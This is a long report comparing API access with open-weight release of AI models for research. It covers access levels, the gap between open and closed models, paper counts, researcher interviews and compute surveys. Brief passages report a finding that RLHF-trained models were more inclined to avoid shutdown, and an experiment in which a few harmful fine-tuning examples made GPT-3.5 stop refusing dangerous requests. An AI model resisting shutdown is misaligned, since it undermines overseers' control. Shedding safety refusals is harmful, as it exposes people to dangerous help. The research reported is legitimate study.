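# Whether structured access to AI models delivers the scientific and economic benefits of openness

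## What API access and open weights let a user do

Under structured access, the developer of an artificial intelligence model keeps the model and lets other people use it through an interface the developer controls. The interface is usually an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to the model and receive its outputs. OpenAI offers its GPT models this way, and Anthropic its Claude models. Other developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and nobody can run the model without them. A model is closed if the developer keeps its weights.

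Supporters of openness say it lets outsiders study a model, repeat each other's experiments, adapt the model to their needs, run it on their own machines, build new products and research on it, and often pay less. Publishing weights is also risky because the developer cannot take them back or see what people do with them. Supporters of structured access think offering a model through an interface can preserve most of these benefits while limiting misuse. Critics reply that this prevents much research and lets the developer decide what anyone may study.

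### Shevlane's proposal

In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) defines the approach as "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user", which the developer builds by technical and often bureaucratic means. The arrangement should prevent harmful use, intended or not, and stop the user from getting around the restrictions by modifying or copying the system. Shevlane separates use controls (who may use the model, for what, and with which capabilities) from modification and reproduction controls. Use controls are fragile without the others, because someone who holds the weights can train away the refusals that the developer trained into the model.

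A file of weights is both information that people can inspect, copy and pass on and a tool that does useful work on the right computer. Shevlane compares access to the tool alone with a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Publishing only part of the information is a poor substitute, because users have either too little to run the model or enough to do anything with it. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the final piece of code that produces text, because they worried about offensive outputs. Some users found a replacement for the missing code online, and the rest could not get replies from the chatbot.

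Shevlane claimed that better interfaces would let structured access "recover some of the benefits of the open-source approach", in particular the ability to modify a model and to study how it works. A developer could vet a proposed modification and then allow it without releasing the model, or a researcher could send in an analysis program for the developer to run on the private model. The claim that an interface can keep the benefits of openness and drop the risks is stronger, and whether it holds depends largely on which parts of a model the interface exposes.

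### One prompt, followed through a model

Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is", and suppose that a model answers "Canberra".

The software first splits the prompt into tokens, the pieces of text that a language model works with. A short common word is usually one token, and a longer word may become several. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation" split into "com", "put" and "ation". Anyone who runs the weights also needs the tokenizer, which does the splitting, and so can see every token, but an API user may not be able to. *The African Language Tax* (2026), which compares how many tokens different languages use, left Claude and Gemini out of its main study because their APIs returned the number of tokens but not the tokens themselves.

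The tokens then pass, as lists of numbers, through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights and sends the results, called activations, to the next layer. Someone who has the weights can record all the activations, while an ordinary API user sees none of them. One use of activations is the "logit lens", which shows the next word the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) applied this method to three small open models. Likely completions typically ranked above unlikely ones from the first layer on, and in GPT-2 and RoBERTa the predictions shifted sharply just before the output. With the Australian prompt, the same method would show at which layer "Canberra" overtakes "Sydney".

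After the last layer the model has a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 5 for "Canberra", 3 for "Sydney" and 1 for "Melbourne". At T = 1, their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of "Canberra" to 98.2%, and raising T to 2 reduces it to 66.5%. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

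A user with the weights can get the probability of every possible next token from a single pass. Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities ("logprobs") for only the few most likely tokens. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) used an API that returned the top five, and set aside results in which valid answers among those five covered less than 90% of the probability. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Claude has never returned logprobs. A user who sees only text has to estimate the probabilities by repeating the request. In the invented example, measuring the share of "Sydney" with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 1,000 requests at T = 1. This requires control of the temperature, but the services that *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) used to reach Claude and GPT-5.6 accepted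 no temperature setting.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, changes the model's weights. The user supplies examples, such as a few thousand questions about capitals with answers in Māori. A training program calculates which direction to move each weight to make those answers more likely (the gradient), shifts the weights slightly that way, and repeats. If a closed API offers fine-tuning, the user uploads the examples and can query the altered model, but doesn't receive the new weights. Someone who has the weights can also choose the training method, penalize particular behaviors or freeze some layers.

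### Five kinds of access

Bucknall and Trager wanted to find the minimum access outside researchers need, and they sorted research on language models into five kinds. The studies named here are among their examples.

Sampling means sending prompts to a model and collecting the outputs automatically. It includes seeing token probabilities and choosing how the software draws tokens. Raphaël Millière needed only basic sampling to test whether made-up words could steer image generators toward particular pictures. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had to fine-tune language models to predict whether the models could answer a given question.

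Inspecting a model means examining its weights, activations and gradients. Collin Burns and colleagues searched activations for a signal that separates true statements from false ones, without using labeled answers. Modifying a model means changing those internals, permanently or while it runs. Kevin Meng and colleagues did this to find where a GPT model stores a particular fact and to overwrite that fact. Information about the model, which Bucknall and Trager call "meta" access, includes the training data, the architecture, snapshots from earlier in training and related models of other sizes. Danny Hernandez and colleagues used such information to measure how repeating part of the training data affects a model.

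Users can sometimes modify a model without being able to inspect it. A researcher can switch off one component and watch how the answer changes without seeing the component's original values, so a structured access interface could in principle permit the experiment and keep those values private. But when Bucknall and Trager checked the commercial APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2023, all three offered sampling, only OpenAI offered token probabilities or standard fine-tuning, and none let users inspect or modify internals.

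*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses a coarser scale with three levels: black-box access to outputs, grey-box access to some internals or to log-probabilities, and white-box access to all internals. On that scale, an API that returns five log-probabilities can be at the same level as one that exposes hidden activations, although the two would support very different research.

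### Open weights, full openness and hosted models

A user who has the weights gets the first four kinds of access, but only part of the information about the model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) therefore distinguishes "open weights" from "open source", which adds the training data and code. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi are open-weight. EleutherAI's Pythia and the OLMo models, which Nathan Lambert helped build, are open source. Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with much of their data, sit in between. Full openness is rare among prominent models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. In the Australian example, a user with the weights can trace how "Canberra" emerges from layer to layer, but needs the training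 data to look up how often the fact appears in it.

Licenses also vary. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT license, whereas Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from inference services above a revenue threshold.

Users who download a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, even at reduced numerical precision. Many users therefore use a hosted open model, which a third party runs and sells access to through an API. *Dutch Books for Language Models*, for example, used OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B through the host Groq and several other open models through DeepInfra.

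| | Closed model, developer's API | Open-weight model, host's API | Open-weight model, user's hardware | Fully open model, user's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Yes, within the developer's settings | Yes, within the host's settings | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
| Fine-tuning | If the developer offers it | If the host offers it | Any method | Any method |
| Inspecting and modifying | Not in ordinary APIs | Rarely, but the weights are available elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
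| Training data and code | Secret | Usually secret | Usually secret | Public |

Day to day, using a hosted open model is much like using a closed one, except that the user can move the same model to another host or to a private machine. The user can't be sure, however, exactly what the host is running. Solaiman and colleagues point out that an interface can hide layers on top of a model, such as content filters. A small literature now covers ways to detect hosts that substitute one model for another. As part of this work, *Forty Questions* (2026) presents a method for identifying a model from its one-word answers.

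### How far open-weight models trail

Developers do not offer their strongest models both through an API and as open weights, which makes the two kinds of access harder to compare. Mozilla reports that on September 1, 2026, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests, were closed and the next four were open. Users must often choose between limited access to a stronger model and deeper access to a weaker one. When a study of an open-weight model fails to find some ability, the reason may therefore be the model rather than the kind of access. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that the large open models of 2023 struggled to keep track of variables such as x and y, so there was little point in studying how they did it.

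How much a user gives up by choosing the weights depends on the gap between open-weight and closed models, which several groups have expressed in months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figure. It counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. By then the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag grows each day until a better open model appears, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4.

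Epoch AI, a research group, instead averages the lag over time. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model on its own index, which combines many benchmarks, and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three from January 2023 to October 2025. This test is lenient, since the open model has to come out ahead in only 5% of statistical resamples. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

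Mozilla estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months by fitting trends to data from METR, an independent evaluator. METR estimates the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which a model fails half the time. For closed models, that length doubled roughly every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means the leading closed model handled tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as the leading open model did. For open models, it doubled every 3.9 months, which would close the gap if the faster growth lasted, though Mozilla calls its calculation simplified.

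The headline figures put open models 3 to 4.5 months behind closed ones, but they probably understate the gap somewhat. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. Government testers have also reported longer lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the American frontier in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025, according to figures quoted in Import AI (2026). These comparisons cannot include models that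 closed developers have built but not released, which both Epoch and Raschka warn may be further ahead.

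## What published papers do with open and closed models

Researchers who choose between a stronger closed model and a weaker one with downloadable weights usually name the one they chose in their published papers. Some studies rely on close reading of a few hundred papers to learn what researchers did with a model. Others use software to count how often each kind of model appears in hundreds of thousands of papers.

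### Eight uses of a model

The most detailed reading of published papers is *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) chose eight families of open-weight language models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3 (April 2024). For each family, they reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named it in the title or abstract, 557 papers in all. They kept the 258 in which researchers did something that required the weights, and counted a use only if a passage in the paper supported it. A few papers appear under more than one family, so the 258 include only 242 different papers.

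They sorted the ways of working with a model into eight categories. Prompting needs only an interface, while the other seven always or nearly always need the weights. The shares below add up to more than 100% because many papers used models in several ways.

Fine-tuning was by far the most common, at 67%. Researchers at Ohio State University built a chemistry dataset and trained several open models on it, and one of these models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Other researchers invented new fine-tuning methods. In 2021, Stanford researchers used GPT-2 to demonstrate prefix-tuning, which adapts a model to a task while leaving a large part of its parameters unchanged. Later papers have cited that work more than 4,000 times.

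In 27% of the papers, researchers examined a model's internals. One group reverse-engineered the feed-forward layers, a basic component of most language models, to see how the model forms a prediction. Another used its knowledge of a model's internals to craft images that controlled the model's output more than 80% of the time.

Compression, also 27%, makes a model smaller or cheaper to run. Nvidia researchers reduced a Mistral model from 12 billion parameters to 8 billion and a Llama 3.1 model from 8 billion to 4 billion. They removed parameters and then used each original model to train its smaller version.

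Modification (16%) covers other changes to how a model works. Researchers in Singapore found the layers of Llama 2 and Mistral that matter most for safety and edited them so the models resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

The remaining uses are rarer. About 8% of the papers continued a model's pretraining, which takes far more text than fine-tuning and updates most or all of the weights. One group did this to Llama 2 with a large collection of medical articles and guidelines. Another 8% combined models. Researchers at Cairo University, for example, joined an image model trained on chest X-rays to a language model that writes the radiology report. Only three papers benchmarked hardware. In one, researchers compressed a version of Llama 3 that could handle images and tested it on a MacBook and a Xiaomi phone.

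For comparison, Miller and colleagues reviewed 195 papers that named GPT-4 or Claude 3. Researchers had used the model in 129 of them, and all 129 involved prompting. The work was varied. One team measured how well 26 models write code, and another had GPT-4 produce more than a million ratings and comments for training other models. None of the 129 papers fine-tuned GPT-4 or Claude 3. Because some APIs allowed fine-tuning, Miller and colleagues searched separately for examples and found eight papers, all on GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which brought the closed-model total to 137.

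Those eight papers give some idea of when an API is enough. One team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples and found that it stopped refusing dangerous requests. The API suited this experiment because the team wanted a capable model with safety training and needed to see only its answers. Another team trained GPT-3.5 to plan the movements of a self-driving car. They could not measure the model's response time through the API, so they could not say whether it was fast enough for a real car.

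### Which uses an API could offer

Miller and colleagues judged whether a paper needed the weights by comparing its method with what OpenAI's fine-tuning API offered. In June 2025 that API accepted up to 512 megabytes of data by default, had three training methods and let users set a few training parameters. It returned the model's errors during training but nothing about its internals. Most of the papers that fine-tuned or examined open models could not have used the API, though in some cases Miller and colleagues could not tell because the papers did not state how much data they used.

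The options available through APIs changed during the study. Many papers in the sample used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Miller and colleagues classed it as needing the weights because no API offered it when the papers were written. OpenAI has since added it to its API. The list of seven uses therefore partly reflects what developers had chosen to offer by 2024. Miller and colleagues accept that developers could in theory offer much more, but they expect concerns about intellectual property and revenue to limit what APIs allow.

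Some of the uses are harder to imagine through an interface, however good. Testing a model on a phone requires putting the weights on the phone. Compression researchers often publish the smaller model, as Nvidia's did with the compressed Mistral, and a developer that wants to keep its weights private would be unlikely to allow that.

### What the CSET sample can support

Miller and colleagues wanted to know what weights make possible, so they excluded papers that only prompt a model from their open sample but kept them in the closed one. A paper that names Llama 3 and GPT-4 in its abstract and only sends both models the same questions would therefore count only in the closed sample. Because of this rule, the contrast between seven uses for open models and one for closed models reflects only the range of uses. The study can't show what share of work on open models needs the weights, or whether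 that work is worth more than the work done by prompting.

The 299 papers that Miller and colleagues rejected don't help much with the first question either. Some only prompted an open model, but many named a model without using it, and some keyword matches were unrelated to the model. The sample also leans toward papers about models. The search would have missed a sociologist's paper that used Llama to sort survey answers, for example, if it mentioned Llama only in the methods section. Miller and colleagues saw no reason to think that such papers use models differently, but that seems doubtful, since a paper that names its model in the abstract is more likely to be studying or changing the model.

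*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much research needs more than an ordinary API. The team collected papers on foundation models (large pretrained models that people adapt to many tasks) from eight leading machine-learning and language conferences between 2022 and 2024, and used GPT-4o mini to sort them by stage of development. Of these papers, 36.1% dealt with training a finished model further, 13.3% with pretraining, and 48.7% with inference, meaning how a model behaves and performs once it is running. A fine-tuning API could support some of the papers on further training. The inference papers include prompting studies as well as work on making models run more efficiently, which often needs the weights. Work that ordinary APIs do not support is therefore a large part of the field at these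 conferences. The shares could be very different in medicine or economics, where the model is mostly a tool.

### Half a million papers

*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, by Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT FutureTech (2025), covers all of science. The group listed 1,629 foundation models released by 2024 and found 522,248 papers that cite them. They used a language model to classify each citation, based on the surrounding three sentences, as a mere mention of the model, unchanged use or customization by further training. They then used hand-labeled sentences to correct the totals for the classifier's false positives. Treating every citation as a use would have overstated adoption by 160%.

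Open-weight models made up 78% of the models that researchers adopted from 2019 on. Researchers customized the model in 40% of open adoptions and 18% of closed ones. Between 2020 and 2023, unmodified use of closed models grew 423% a year, compared with 24% for open models.

The 78% figure is good evidence that science has relied heavily on downloadable models, but we can infer little from it about what scientists do when the alternative is a stronger closed language model. Vision models account for 62% of use and language models for 25%. The most popular model in computer science, engineering and medicine is ResNet-152, which classifies images. In chemistry, 56% of adoptions are of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Nearly three-quarters of the models adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than a current chatbot. A biologist who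 downloads an image classifier probably hasn't considered a closed language model such as Claude as an alternative. Scientists also had many more open models to choose from. Of the models on the list, 48% were open-weight, only 8.6% were available solely through an interface, and the rest were unreleased or undocumented.

The customization gap has a similar problem. APIs that hold researchers back would produce such a gap, but the kind of model matters too. In chemistry, 89% of adopted models are open, but only 13% of adopters customize them, presumably because AlphaFold already does what chemists want. In linguistics, 86% of adopted models are open and 47% of adopters customize them. The most popular model in linguistics is BERT, an older language model that people usually fine-tune for each task. Some of the difference between 40% and 18% may therefore come from which models happen to be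 open.

Even 18% is high compared with the CSET sample, in which nobody fine-tuned GPT-4 or Claude 3. The most likely explanation is that the MIT count covers every closed model, including GPT-3, which OpenAI let people fine-tune.

Use of closed models grew 423% a year, or about 143-fold in three years, compared with 1.9-fold for growth of 24% a year. But closed models started from almost nothing in 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3 only through an API, so they could grow 143-fold and still be a minority. Customization of closed models grew more slowly, at 181% a year, or about 22-fold in three years. Most of the researchers who took up closed models in those years evidently used them without customizing them.

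### Larger models and citations

Trišović and colleagues also found that papers using larger models are cited more and appear in journals with higher impact factors (roughly, the average number of citations a journal's recent articles receive). Since 2020, a tenfold increase in a model's parameters was associated with 1.2 times as many citations and an impact factor 0.9 higher, after adjusting for field and year of publication. The largest models have mostly been closed, so a reader might conclude that closed models produce better science.

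The data do not support that step. The regression measures size and has no term for access, so a paper using the open 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 would count in favor of large models just as one using GPT-4 would. The adjustment also leaves out the team's money, reputation and choice of topic. Hao and colleagues found that institutions with more computing power tend to produce more-cited papers on foundation models. A wealthy laboratory can afford large models, and it would probably attract citations whichever model it used. Topic matters too, since a 2023 computer science paper about a chatbot had a much bigger audience than one about image segmentation from the same year.

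The regressions also account for only about 14% of the variation in citations and 9% in impact factor, and Trišović and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. They did not compare similar teams doing similar work with open and closed models of about equal ability, which would be a fair test. Even then, citations would not measure whether the results are sound. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that valid inference often depends on information available only for open-weight models.

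### Why other counts put closed models ahead

Closed models can come out ahead when the count is limited to language models. For *Position*, a paper about language models in healthcare, Xu, Ding and Bu (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of everything on the preprint server arXiv up to June 2024 and found 6,198 papers that named a specific language model. Of these, 2,982 named only closed models, 2,283 only open ones and 933 both, so closed models appeared in 63% of the papers and open models in 52%.

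Papers on human-computer interaction and on computing and society used closed models more often than open ones, while the reverse was true in machine learning and distributed computing. Xu and colleagues think this is because researchers in the first two fields want a model that reasons well, while those in the other two want to study or improve training.

Their count excludes the image classifiers and protein models that dominate the MIT data, which probably explains most of the difference between the two counts. It also counts mentions of a model's name, so it can include abstracts that name GPT-4 only as a baseline. The MIT count may have undercounted closed models because it depends on formal citations and can miss models announced in blog posts.

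In the MIT data, 78% of the models adopted in medical papers are open. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) counted 8,931 mentions of language models in the abstracts of biomedical papers from 2022 to March 2026. Of these, 77.7% were of commercial closed models, 10.1% were of consumer products such as Microsoft Copilot, and only 12.2% were of open-weight models. Both figures can be right, because the medical papers in the MIT data mostly use vision models such as ResNet, and the 2026 paper counted only generative language models. Medical researchers seem to download a model to analyze scans and use a commercial service to generate or interpret text.

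### Counts from 2026

The CSET, MIT and arXiv data all end in 2024, before the rise of DeepSeek and the later Qwen models. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026), a follow-up to the MIT study, uses data up to 2025. But it includes only models with at least three years of data after release, so it cannot cover the latest ones.

The best current figures come from *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026), which searched the full text of 21 million papers. It used classifiers to separate papers that used a language model from those that only mentioned one, and to remove statements that a chatbot had helped write the paper. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

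Dunivin splits the papers into those that used a single family of models and those that used several. The single-family papers are more informative about which models researchers choose, because the researchers had to settle on one family. In 2023, 80.9% of these papers used GPT. By the first half of 2026, GPT's share had fallen to 44.2%, and 44.0% used an open-weight family. Gemini and Claude accounted for another 10.2%, so closed models still led, but by a small margin.

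Open-weight models appeared in 87.2% of the 2026 papers that used several model families, and GPT appeared in 64.6%. These papers mostly compare models and cover three or four families on average, so nearly any popular model has a good chance of being included.

| Count | Period | What it counts | Open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trišović and colleagues | 2019–2024 | Adoptions of foundation models of all kinds | 78% | At most 22% |
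| Xu and colleagues | To June 2024 | arXiv papers naming a language model in the title or abstract | 52% | 63% |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | 2022–March 2026 | Language models named in biomedical abstracts | 12% | 88% |
| Dunivin, single-family papers | January–June 2026 | Papers using one family of language models | 44% | 54% (GPT, Gemini and Claude) |
| Dunivin, multi-family papers | January–June 2026 | Papers using several families | 87% | At least 65% (GPT alone) |

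The large shift toward open-weight models does not show that researchers wanted the weights. Among papers that used a single model family, half of the open-weight choices were Qwen, while the share using Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026. After adjusting for date and subject, Dunivin estimates that papers from Chinese institutions had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% for papers with no visible link to China. Papers from Chinese institutions were slightly less likely to use open-weight models from elsewhere, at 15.0% compared with 18.5%. If their researchers had been choosing models for openness itself, they should have used more of those as well. Dunivin suggests that price, performance, language and local availability explain more, though the data cannot separate these motives.

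Papers linked to China account for only part of the shift toward open-weight models. Among papers whose authors' countries are known, the open-weight share of single-family papers rose by 23.1 percentage points between 2023 and 2026, and papers with no observed link to China contributed 9.2 of those points. Many of the newest Qwen papers are missing from this calculation because the database does not record where their authors work.

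Dunivin's count also treats all uses alike. A team that retrained Qwen on its own machines and a team that sent Qwen a few hundred prompts through a hosting company each add one paper to the open-weight total, although a closed API could have served the second team just as well.

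## What researchers say limited access costs them

Counts of published papers leave out projects that researchers gave up because they lacked the access they needed. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager made the first systematic attempt to learn about these projects. They counted the ways AI safety papers had used models, then interviewed 12 researchers about how access affected their work.

### Who studied whose models

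For the count, they collected the safety papers that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture had published since 2020, and added relevant papers that cited those. Company researchers wrote 37 of the resulting 66 papers, academics 18, mixed teams 10 and an independent researcher one. We can't infer much about the field from the companies' large share, because the search started from company publications.

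The company and academic papers differed in which models they studied. Of the 37 company papers, 26 used only models that the company had built. Of the 18 academic papers, only one used solely in-house models, while ten used open models, five used an API and two used a mixture.

Reliance on APIs also varied by the kind of research. Five of the 15 papers that tested what models can do, or how safely they behave, relied entirely on an API. None of the 19 papers on alignment (making models behave as their users want) or the 25 on interpretability (trying to explain how models work inside) did so. Almost three-quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning.

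### Twelve interviews

Six of the interviewees worked at universities, four worked at AI companies, and two were academics on sabbatical at companies. Seven of the eight academics, but none of the four company researchers, said that access had determined which projects they pursued.

One academic recalled that their lab had "just settled on other projects to avoid the limitations". Another needed fine-tuning access to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behavior. Open models did not solve the problem, because the largest ones were too expensive and complicated to fine-tune. A third wanted to compare fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's judgments of its answers. OpenAI's API did not offer RLHF.

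Eight interviewees, including three who were not primarily academics, complained about missing information. One mentioned a published finding that models trained with RLHF were more inclined to avoid being shut down. This finding would be worrying if the tendency had emerged by itself, but much less so if some training examples had encouraged it. Outsiders could not check because they had no access to the examples.

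Bucknall and Trager found the same problem in published work. The pseudonymous writer janus attributed a model's odd behavior to RLHF, then learned after publication that the model had apparently never been trained that way. Jerry Wei and colleagues left InstructGPT and GPT-3 out of one comparison because they could not tell whether training to follow instructions was the only difference between the two models. In both cases, the researchers could run the models but could not explain the results.

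Other researchers managed well with an ordinary API. One thought that cheap, extensive sampling was enough to answer important safety questions with fairly high confidence. But a PhD student pointed out that getting statistically significant results could be expensive without free credits from the developer.

Seven of the 12 researchers brought up abilities that appear only in large models. For studying these abilities, limited access to a strong model was better than full access to a weak one. One researcher was studying whether language models could improve by using their own feedback. The method failed even on the largest downloadable models, so the researcher concluded that "using the API was our only choice, basically".

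That choice is probably less stark now. Open-weight models trail public closed ones by months, so a researcher who needs the weights of a model with a new ability may be able to wait for an open one. Waiting doesn't help researchers who want to study the strongest models while people are using them.

Interpretability researchers needed the deepest access, but in 2023 they were held back less by access than by their methods, which were too immature for the largest models. Much of their work used tiny models built for the purpose. Interviewees disagreed about whether an API could ever serve them. One thought some experiments could trace how information moves through a model without showing the researcher the underlying numbers. Another replied that even this would reveal the number and type of the model's layers, which developers tend to keep secret.

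The interviews are good evidence that these problems exist, but 12 people are too few to show how common the problems are. One interviewee supplied several of the most concrete examples, those about RLHF and self-generated feedback.

### The research API, three years on

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build "research APIs" to give vetted researchers more access than commercial customers get. These would provide information about models, token probabilities, stable versions, fine-tuning, and families of related models. Only the most trusted researchers would get the more sensitive features, and a board independent of the company's own research could decide who qualified. The proposal left out inspecting and changing model internals, which they considered too sensitive while the methods were still immature.

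Under this proposal, researchers who received details of a model's training would have to promise not to share them, which could prevent them from publishing results that depended on those details.

By late 2026, the large developers offered some of the five features through their ordinary APIs, but none was fully available from all three of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Information about models is still scarce. OpenAI's documentation page for GPT-6 Astra lists the model's price, maximum input length and knowledge cutoff date (April 30, 2026), but not its size, its training data or how OpenAI trained it.

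**Access to token probabilities** has become worse since 2023. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that Google's Gemini stopped returning them with version 3.0 Pro, and that the maximum number of alternative tokens returned fell from 20 in GPT-4o to five in GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, token probabilities and temperature settings are unavailable whenever a model reasons before it answers. Users can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, though they can in the cheaper GPT-6 Luna.

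Limited access affects some research much more than other research. The main test in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) required the probability that a model would give to an action chosen by the researchers. At best, closed APIs returned probabilities only for text the model had generated. The researchers therefore asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini whether each proposed action was justified, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They describe this test as weaker than their main one and not equivalent to it.

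On the other hand, *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence*, by Yu-Chung Hsiao, reports a substitute for token probabilities in one common use. Researchers often have a language model grade texts, and they have used token probabilities to get finer scores. Hsiao instead told the model that it tended to be overconfident, had it argue both sides, and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. On newer GPT models, this performed better than the probability method on tasks where human graders disagree. Hsiao could compare the two methods only on GPT models because the other two companies' newest models returned no probabilities.

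Developers offer stable versions of their models for a limited time. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal concerns require faster action. It plans to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, 16 months after its release. That is long enough to finish many studies, but Bucknall and Trager wanted older models to stay available so that others could repeat the work and compare old models with new ones.

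Google offers the most fine-tuning options. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* covers training on examples, and its *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite as available for reinforcement learning. These options partly allow the comparison that the interviewee could not make in 2023. According to the software company Tessl (2026), business customers can fine-tune Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. OpenAI's own fine-tuning service will stop accepting new jobs in January 2027.

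OpenAI sells several GPT-6 models. Its guide compares them by intelligence, speed and cost, but doesn't give their sizes or the differences in their training. A researcher studying how an ability grows with size needs models that differ in size and little else, so the GPT-6 family is of little use for that question.

### Surveys of hardware and tools

Later surveys have asked more about computing hardware than about access to models. The two are connected, because downloadable weights are of limited use to a researcher who can't run them.

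*$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed academics about the computing power they had for experiments. A typical respondent could use four graphics processors (GPUs) for days at a time. One professor's college had no computing cluster, only a desktop with four consumer GPUs. Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight high-end GPUs, so many academics would have to use the largest open models through someone else's API.

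*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that 85% of respondents to a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers had no budget for cloud computing, so renting more hardware was not a realistic option for most of them. Public computing resources in the United States do not make up for this, since the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on them from 2014 to 2023.

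*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), a survey of language-technology researchers, found unequal access to hardware. Of those who reported how many GPUs they could use, 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen people, or 6.6%, had access to 85.6% of all the GPUs reported. About 73% of participants answered this question, a figure that doesn't count people who ignored the survey invitation.

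In a CSET survey of more than 400 AI researchers, respondents named talent more often than computing power as a limit on which projects they pursued, and data more often than computing power as a reason for rejecting projects. *Resource Democratization*, a research paper on the same survey, reports more than 500 participants and few differences between academia and industry. The CSET researchers wrote on the science site AIhub that they had expected computing power to come first. They also found that respondents who used more computing power worried about it more.

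This last result has at least two explanations. Researchers with modest needs may have all the hardware they want, or they may have chosen modest projects to fit the hardware they had. Bucknall and Trager's interviews make the second explanation plausible, but the survey can't show which is correct.

Many researchers outside computer science may need neither an API nor the weights. The Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM) asked members and non-members which AI tools they had used "for your research or policy analysis in the past 12 months", and received 322 responses, according to its *2026 AI Survey* (2026). APPAM's *AI Survey Questions and Results* reports that 84% of those who answered had used general-purpose assistants, 8% had used an API, and 9% had developed, fine-tuned or locally run a model. The question was about use, so these figures don't show how many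 others wanted an API or weights but couldn't get them.

There is much less evidence on how much academics can spend on APIs. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report from a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists paid APIs among the resources academics use and notes that the newer models cost money. The 85% without a cloud budget may be able to pay for API calls, which can cost far less than renting GPUs.

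People also chose whether to answer these surveys. *$100K or 100 Days* recruited respondents through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, and APPAM used social media, a newsletter and email. Nobody knows how many people saw either invitation, so neither survey has a meaningful response rate. Researchers who feel short of hardware may be more likely to answer a survey about it, which would exaggerate the shortage. The surveys could also understate it, because people who left the field for lack of resources probably never saw the questions.

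### Projects nobody proposed

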